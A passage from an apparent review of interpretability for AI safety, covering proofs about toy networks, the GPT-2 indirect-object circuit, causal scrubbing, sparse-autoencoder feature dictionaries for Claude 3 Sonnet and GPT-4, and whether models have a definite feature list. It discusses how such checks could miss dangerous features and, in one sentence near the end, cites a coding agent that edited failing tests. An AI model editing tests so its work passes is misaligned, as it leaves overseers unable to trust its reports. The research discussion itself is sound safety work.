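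The third proof also uses the fact that the head's attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number it attends to. This proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten at all the part of the proof that bounds the weights that do the copying, apparently because they didn't understand how those weights produce a copy.

The tightness of the bound depended on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. When proofs of the same type treated attention as depending only on size, the bound tended to be tighter for networks where this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can therefore grade a mechanistic explanation from any source, for both accuracy and simplicity. This is better than judging explanations by whether they sound right, provided that someone can write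 the proof.

### Why noise spoils short proofs

An explanation of a network usually describes its weights only approximately. In the networks that find the largest number, one pattern dominates the table of attention scores from each number to each other number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, and what remains looks like noise.

This table is the product of several smaller matrices. A very short proof would replace each matrix with its dominant pattern and bound the resulting errors. The individual errors are small, and in the real network they mostly don't build up when the matrices multiply. But Gross and colleagues had no short explanation for this, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guaranteed accuracy trivial. Multiplying out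 the matrices would give the true error but make the proof longer.

If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 100. Someone who knows only the size of the errors can't rule out the worst case.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up. If they are right, better interpretability won't remove the obstacle. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, but these would lack some of what makes a proof attractive for safety.

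### A circuit in a real language model

The networks above only do arithmetic and comparison. GPT-2 small is a real, though old, language model from OpenAI, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it does indirect object identification, which means completing a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. On sentences made from 15 templates, the model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score is 3.56 higher on average.

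Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends to another part of the model with what it would send if the names were random, and looked for replacements that reduced the gap in scores. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from John. The last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

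They judged the circuit by three criteria. Let F(M) be the average gap in scores for the whole model M, and let F(C) be the average gap when only the circuit C works normally and the output of every other head is replaced with average values.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of parts of the circuit, where ∖K means that those parts are knocked out.
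- Minimality requires that for every head in the circuit there is some set K such that, once K is gone, removing the head as well makes a substantial difference to F.

Completeness is meant to catch redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. An account that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers knock out that circuit, the model still succeeds, although the account predicts that it will fail.

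Something similar happened in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name. The gap in scores fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying it instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later found that such compensation is noisy and imperfect but occurs across the whole range of text that models train on. Ablation can therefore make an important component look almost useless.

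Even with the backup heads, the circuit didn't fully pass the completeness test. It did well when the researchers chose K at random or knocked out a whole group of heads. But when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the problem. The circuit did satisfy minimality, though some heads contributed only about 1% of the original gap.

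The account also omits the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running normally in all of these tests. The model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is knocked out, so the 26 heads depend on a lot of computation that nobody had explained.

The circuit still led to a useful prediction. Since the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name, Mary, and the model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

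Explaining how the model handles this one kind of sentence took a great deal of work and would add almost nothing to coverage of the model's ordinary use. The explanation may not even extend to close variants. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits that automatic methods found on one form of the task got noticeably different faithfulness scores on other forms, such as passive sentences.

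### Refining an account of induction heads

The usual account of how a model continues A B C A B with C is short and convincing. It involves two attention heads, and the later one is called an induction head. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how much of the model's computation this account describes.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a way to test an explanation of a model. An explanation implies which activations don't matter, so researchers replace those activations with ones from a different input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

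*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The researchers measured loss only on predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction tends to help there. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. They tested how much of this 0.053 increase an explanation could undo.

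The usual account of induction heads restored 35%. Its claims each restored more when tested separately: 90% for the claim about what the heads copy, 79% for the claim about how they recognize the right position, and 51% for the claim about what they search for.

The researchers then refined the account in steps. Including the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 62%. Letting the induction heads match on the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving these heads and the head that copies from the previous position intact raised the figure to 91%. But this explains less about what the heads do, so the researchers replaced it with the more specific claim that the heads attending to copies behave as if they attended only to the current token. This final version restored 86%.

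The drop from 91% to 86% was probably an improvement. Anyone can restore 100% by declaring that every activation matters, so the percentage is informative only alongside a measure of how much the explanation rules out. The 86% is also a share of a 0.053 difference on selected tokens, which is much less than 86% of what even this small model does.

### Attempts on larger networks

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for many layers at once. The paper tries this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories.

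The proof goes through the model layer by layer. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error and δₗ is the new error that the crosscoder makes there. With K = 3 and δ = 0.01 at every layer, the bound after ten layers is about 295, although the individual errors are tiny. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the full model.

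Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied an average of 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty. This should help with proofs, but the bound for the whole model remains vacuous.

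The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, now pursues estimates instead of proofs. An estimate doesn't have to assume the worst case for noise, and it could still help with rare behavior. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a network whose output depends on three independent conditions all being true. Estimating the probability that all three hold by running random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million in total.

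In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC outperformed sampling on actual networks by calculating how the weights transform the whole distribution of inputs. But those networks were untrained, with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the result, describes extending the method to trained networks as work in progress.

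Trained networks are hard for this approach even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC counts a network as fully understood only if the explanation's total "surprise", measured in bits, is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. Every check that could have come out otherwise adds to the surprise, as does whatever the explanation fails to predict. For a network with 10 parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers, the total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough.

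The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The modular addition network is about 7,000 times as large, and Nanda and colleagues described its algorithm as fully reverse engineered. The size of the largest explained network therefore depends heavily on what counts as a full explanation.

ARC also put substantial effort into understanding a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. These mostly track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. Extending this idea, the researchers hand-built a network that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently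 as by running it on random inputs.

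## How many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features were found

Nobody has explained a commercial language model as thoroughly as researchers have explained the modular addition network. But in May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a large attempt to list the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized model. Listing features is the first stage of enumerative safety. The paper describes sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million dictionary entries. The researchers also checked these entries against concepts that were clearly part of the model's knowledge, which gives some idea of how many features they missed.

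The researchers studied the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers add to, at a single point halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

### How the autoencoder produces a list

Let x be the D numbers in the residual stream at one token position, scaled so that their squared length averages D. The autoencoder first computes how active each dictionary entry i is:

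fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimize the average, over many tokens, of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ (5 in this study) sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

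The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. Suppose only one feature is present, with true strength a and estimated strength f, and its dictionary entry has a direction of length 1. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. So the estimate is too low by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 is left out of the reconstruction. The researchers thought this effect, called shrinkage, did significant harm however large the dictionary was.

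They trained three dictionaries:

| Entries | Dead entries | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

An entry counts as dead if it never activates in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Most dead entries are presumably failures of training, but this test can't distinguish a failure from a very rare feature. A good entry for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would be counted as dead in about nine out of ten such samples.

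On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The share of variance explained is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score zero. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore outside the list altogether.

Many live entries were easy to understand. In the largest dictionary, one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to the production of biological weapons. When the researchers had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random entries and 100 random neurons and then predict their activity, it did significantly better on the entries. For four entries with simple labels, they also confirmed that strong activity reliably meant the concept was present. It was harder to measure whether an entry is active whenever its concept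 is present. Safety checks depend more on this second property, because an entry for biological weapons is of little use for detecting discussions of them if it is inactive during half of those discussions.

### Checking the list against known concepts

The completeness test starts with a concept and looks for its entry.

1. The researchers give the model a short text that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and note the five most active entries on the last token.
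2. Claude 3 Sonnet writes a description of each entry, based on text that activates it.
3. A person judges whether any of the descriptions specifically identifies the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the entry.

This standard is fairly strict. A description of mid-20th-century physicists fails if it names Feynman only as an example, but barely passes if it singles him out with the word "especially".

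Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, and it can name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving about 13 for which they found none.

Whether a concept had an entry depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. The researchers took 100 to 200 single-word names from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding an entry passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

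When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by N, the number of live entries in each dictionary, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They speculated that this is related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. If a dictionary covers the most common concepts first, the rarest concepts it covers should have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

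The test could be wrong in either direction for a particular concept, because it misses an entry that was only the sixth most active and accepts one with a suitable description without checking how the model uses it. The frequencies are also approximate, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. The test only works for concepts people can name, which is a bigger problem for enumerative safety because people wouldn't know what prompt to use to find a harmful mechanism that nobody had thought of.

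### A concept that appears once in a billion tokens

Suppose a model has learned a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By the 1/N rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live entries to have an even chance of including it, about 85 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary has. If 65% of the entries were dead, as in that Sonnet dictionary, the new one would need 2.9 billion in total. Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet's residual stream, but if it were 4,096 numbers wide, even a billion entries would require about 8 trillion weights, several times as many as most language models have.

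The amount of training data would have to grow too. If a feature must appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an autoencoder to learn it, the number of training tokens is also proportional to N. Training compute is proportional to the number of entries times the number of tokens, so the compute needed to train one dictionary at one layer would rise by a factor of 85 × 85, or about 7,000.

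Even that would raise the chance of finding the concept to only about 50%. If ten harmful features were this rare and the chances were independent, the dictionary would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing all ten.

A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. The researchers give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. Such combinations help reconstruct activations, but they are a problem for enumerative safety. A dangerous concept could be present only as a combination of harmless-looking features, and someone who read the list one feature at a time would miss it. Checking combinations instead would mean going through the enormous numbers of pairs and triples.

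The researchers had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, and they didn't know how they would tell if they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude too few, even at the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in all the layers with existing methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet did, which they called untenable. They hoped for autoencoders that need less computation, perhaps by running only part of the dictionary on each token, or that learn rare features from less data.

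### Running GPT-4 on reconstructed activations

About two weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which describes a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million entries, trained on 40 billion tokens. They replaced the penalty on activity, which had caused the shrinkage, with a rule that keeps the k most active entries on each token and sets the others to zero. To prevent dead entries, they started training with each entry's eᵢ matched to its dᵢ, and they trained dead entries to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the entries were dead, which left about 15 million live ones, more than in the Sonnet dictionary that was twice as large.

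They then tested how well GPT-4 works when the reconstruction replaces the real activations at one layer. The usual score compares the resulting loss with the loss when all the activations at that layer are zero:

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The dictionary scores 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, and zeroing raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% would then mean a loss of 2.18. A language model's loss falls so slowly with additional computation that an increase of 0.18 could be very large.

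Gao and colleagues therefore measured the damage in training computation. GPT-4 running on the reconstruction was only as good as a model trained with 10% of the computation GPT-4 took. I would give this figure much more weight than the 98.2%, because it compares the damage with differences between models that people use.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, says that many of the 16 million entries are still difficult to interpret. It suggests that a full map of a leading model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features, which fits the 1/N rule. Rare entries are also harder to label. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that this entry responds to every "stop". Gao and colleagues expect such errors to get worse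 as entries become more specific.

A larger dictionary would help only so much. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries for the share of variance left unexplained, with n entries of which k are active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The last term doesn't depend on n, so adding entries can't reduce it. With 128 active entries, the formula gives 23% unexplained at 16 million entries, 20% at a billion, and 18% for an infinitely large dictionary. The last two figures are rough extrapolations, because a billion entries is far beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested. They were initially unsure why there should be a floor, and suggested that the activations may contain noise or some other structure that doesn't suit a sparse list.

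### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied the part of the activations x that dictionaries fail to reconstruct, x − x̂, in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It split this error into a part that a linear function of x could predict and the remainder. If a dictionary lacks a feature, the whole feature stays in the error. The feature's strength is roughly a linear function of the activations, so a linear prediction should recover it. The predictable part may therefore include features that a larger dictionary would learn.

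About half of the error was predictable in this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size, as long as the number of active entries was the same, but it fell somewhat in the other layers they examined.

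They then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer missing features, though it may still contain some. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error seems to be information the model uses and not just noise.

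Engels and colleagues had limited success in reducing nonlinear error. A better method for choosing which entries are active cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Dictionaries for earlier parts of the model could predict some of the nonlinear error, at most about 10% of the total error. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Later work on circuits must include such errors as unexplained "error nodes".

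Another difficulty is that some features may have more than one dimension, such as the circle on which the modular addition network places its numbers. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models how such features affect larger dictionaries. An autoencoder can approximate a circle more closely by using more dictionary entries for points on it. This lowers the reconstruction error without adding a new concept to the list, so a lower error doesn't always mean the list is more complete.

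### Dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Sonnet and GPT-4 are now old models. Since 2024, researchers have published dictionaries for many more models and layers, but the dictionaries they describe are mostly smaller. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a dictionary with 2.1 million entries at the middle layer of GPT-4o, with 64 active on each token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but its largest dictionaries have about a million entries and cover only four layers per model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with between 32,000 and 128,000 entries per dictionary.

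Totals across many dictionaries can sound more impressive. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope (2024) had over 30 million entries, but spread over more than 400 dictionaries. Making a dictionary larger doesn't always help. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that on the attention layers of a small Qwen model, dictionaries with 65,000 entries preserved the model's performance less consistently than ones with 16,000.

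AI companies may have larger dictionaries that they haven't described. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the published dictionaries have probably fallen further behind the best models. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an autoencoder for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on activations from 3 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about three times.

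Reconstruction is still far from complete in widely used dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 44 released dictionaries. Two of the dictionaries for the smallest Gemma 2 model left 19% and 23% of the variance unexplained.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a correction to make rare features easier to learn. It points out that the average training update for an entry is proportional to how often its feature is active. For the same error, a feature active on one token in a million gets a thousandth of the update of one active on one in a thousand. The correction divides out the frequency, which should speed up learning, but it can't supply examples that the training text lacks. In an image study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), so few of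 the birds had purple underparts that the autoencoder never learned an entry for them.

It may take less compute to train on text in which the rare concepts are common. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed specialized autoencoders for rare concepts. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 20,480 entries on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using text about pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find the relevant entries, they wrote pairs of queries that were as similar as possible except that only one contained the concept. They kept an entry if it was active on enough of the queries with the concept and on few enough of those without it. This gave them 1,758 safety-related features with written descriptions.

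The number of features found depended heavily on how many dictionary entries could be active at once. At one MLP layer, a dictionary with 200 active entries yielded 1,160 safety-related features. One with 2,000 active entries reconstructed the activations almost perfectly and raised the model's loss by only 0.002, but it yielded no safety-related features.

The descriptions are also rough. When the best of three models wrote them, the activity they predicted correlated with the real activity at 0.33 on average, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 11% of the variance. The count of 1,758 doesn't measure completeness either, because nobody knows how many such features the model has. Weng and colleagues also had to choose the four subjects in advance, so their dictionaries are much less likely to reveal dangers nobody thought to look for.

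## Whether a model has one definite list of features

The plan to find all of a model's features assumes that a definite set exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. If a model has no canonical set, two careful teams could both complete the search and produce different lists.

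### Splitting and absorption

The entries in a dictionary depend on its size. Leask and colleagues recount an example with base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A small dictionary had one entry for base64 text. A larger one had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Splitting makes it unclear how many features there are, but it is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B with one entry for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Someone can check both entries to see whether a token starts with that letter.

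Feature absorption is a worse problem, in which the entry for a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific entry represents that feature instead. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the word "short", the activations contain s + t. If a dictionary had one entry for each direction, both entries would be active with strength 1. The sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of each entry's strength times its length, would be 2λ.

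But the autoencoder can produce exactly the same reconstruction by giving the "short" entry the direction s + t and keeping the "starts with S" entry inactive on that word. The penalty then falls to about 1.41λ, which is λ times the length of s + t. So training favors an entry that means "starts with S, except for the word short".

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, the dependent feature's entry absorbed the other's direction.

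They also traced a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One entry seemed to track "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses). It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. An entry for "short" activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the main entry's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other entry did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the entry's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

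Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Every phishing email is deceptive, so an entry for phishing could absorb the deception direction. In the circuit version of enumerative safety, researchers who traced only the entry labeled "deception" would then miss deception's effects through the phishing entry.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

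Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries just split the entries of smaller ones or also add something new. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In a method they call stitching, they inserted an entry from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. A fall in error means that the entry carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise means that the two dictionaries overlap and the combination counts the same information twice.

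They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. When one of these, an entry for the phrase "make sure", was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, as the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries would suggest.

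The overlapping entries were more surprising, because some resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary at once. For example, a model might represent three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favors the nine, although they add no information.

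To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and represented each direction as a combination of about four of them. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. The parts resembled entries in ordinary dictionaries of about the same size as the meta-SAE. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

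This is decent evidence that many entries in larger dictionaries are not atomic. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the listed parts don't account for much of the average entry. A model could also use "Einstein" as a single unit even if its direction lies close to those for related ideas.

### Two training runs on the same data

Dictionaries can differ even when they have the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity.

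Each entry has one direction for detecting a feature and another for writing it into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries twice, once using each direction. They counted an entry as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

The dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 entries for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% of their roughly 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B.

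Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore contained about 100,000 entries that appeared only once, three times as many entries as any single dictionary has in total.

Many of the unmatched entries were not obviously meaningless. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. On average, though, entries that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

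Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of autoencoder. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was higher for autoencoders that penalize activity than for those that keep a fixed number of entries active, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between small dictionaries trained with the penalty. Llama may therefore have a definite set of features despite the 30% figure, but one training run can't be trusted to find it.

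An older technique, singular value decomposition, avoids part of this problem. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) points out that extracting one more feature with it leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But it can't find more features than the activations have dimensions, which rules it out if superposition is common. Neurons and weights are also the same for every researcher, which is one attraction of methods that use them as units.

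### The case for a definite list

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that a definite list may exist after all and that the instability comes from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They assume that a model's activations on an input x are exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where each aᵢ is a feature's direction, each zᵢ(x) is its strength, and at most K of the M strengths are above zero on any input. Under some further conditions, they prove that no other dictionary with M entries can reproduce every activation using at most K entries at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

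One condition is that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. The colored shapes above fail this condition because nothing is both a circle and a square. Real features probably fail it often too. The theorem also assumes that a sparse list exists, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

The theory makes predictions that could have failed. If there is a true list, larger dictionaries should keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

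The theory also predicts that features lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with one entry learns a blend that is active for all pets. With two entries, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no entry is active for every pet. With three, it can learn each feature separately.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words that start with "a". In a dictionary with 512 entries, the best entry for these words caught 96% of those that start with "ab". With 2,048 entries it caught 24%, and with 131,072 it caught 95%. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries per text as the largest ones. This suggests that splitting mostly results from limiting dictionaries to too few active entries. They suspect that the Sonnet dictionaries had this problem.

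These results make me more optimistic about common features than the earlier studies did. But they come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues say that the residual streams of language models still need testing. Their guarantee is also weak for rare features. It covers a feature only if it occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary combined. A feature that occurs in one text in a million would qualify only if the combined frequency of the omitted features were lower than that. Their simulations recovered many more features than the guarantee requires, but the features that matter most for safety may be the last to become stable.

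### Features that are not single directions

A different difficulty arises if some features need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 in which a group of dictionary entries together represented the days of the week as points around a circle, much as the modular addition network represents its numbers.

A dictionary could describe the circle with seven entries, one for each day, or with four, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. With four entries, two would be active for most days. Turning the axes by 20° would give four new entries that reconstruct the days just as well. Since no set of axes fits the circle better than the others, two training runs may well end up with different ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this could explain some of the disagreement between runs.

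Researchers could still enumerate the features by listing the circle as one item, but they would first have to notice that its entries belong together. They couldn't tell from a label such as "Tuesday" that the model might add two days by moving around the circle. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can also produce curved shapes if they tend to be active together, and they found small sets of entries that form such shapes for dates and colors. In their view, the separate entries are the real features and the curve is a by-product. The choice between these views matters for a safety check, because someone examining one entry at a time might miss a computation that uses the whole circle.

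### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that enumeration depends on a much stronger assumption than the evidence supports. He thinks there is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent many interesting things as directions in activation space. Enumeration requires the strong form, that such directions are all there is, so that the whole computation consists of features acting on other features. It also requires every feature to have a meaning that people can understand, or at least any exceptions to be harmless.

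Smith gives several reasons to doubt this. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count. The count corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and someone who saw only its values on various inputs would struggle to say what it was for. A network could have internal variables like that. Researchers usually label an entry by looking at the text that activates it most, which would work badly for such a variable. The same entry can also play different roles in different circuits. Smith found entries in small models that marked singular and plural nouns in one circuit but looked more specific when judged by their strongest activations.

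The deeper objection is that a system can act on something without representing it anywhere. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bacterium behaves in ways that spread its genes, but it has no internal symbol for that goal. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer one move to another because that move did better on average across the many continuations it searched. The program stores the decision, but may have no part that represents the reason. Similarly, a complete list might contain no feature for a model's harmful goal, just as the coding agent that edited failing tests needed no feature for deception.

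Smith doesn't claim that language models contain a chess-style search, and would be surprised to find one. The examples show only what is possible, and the dangerous properties of real models could all turn out to be explicit. But a guarantee requires ruling out the possibility that some aren't, while the weak form is enough for finding examples of bad behavior.

### Explanations of random networks

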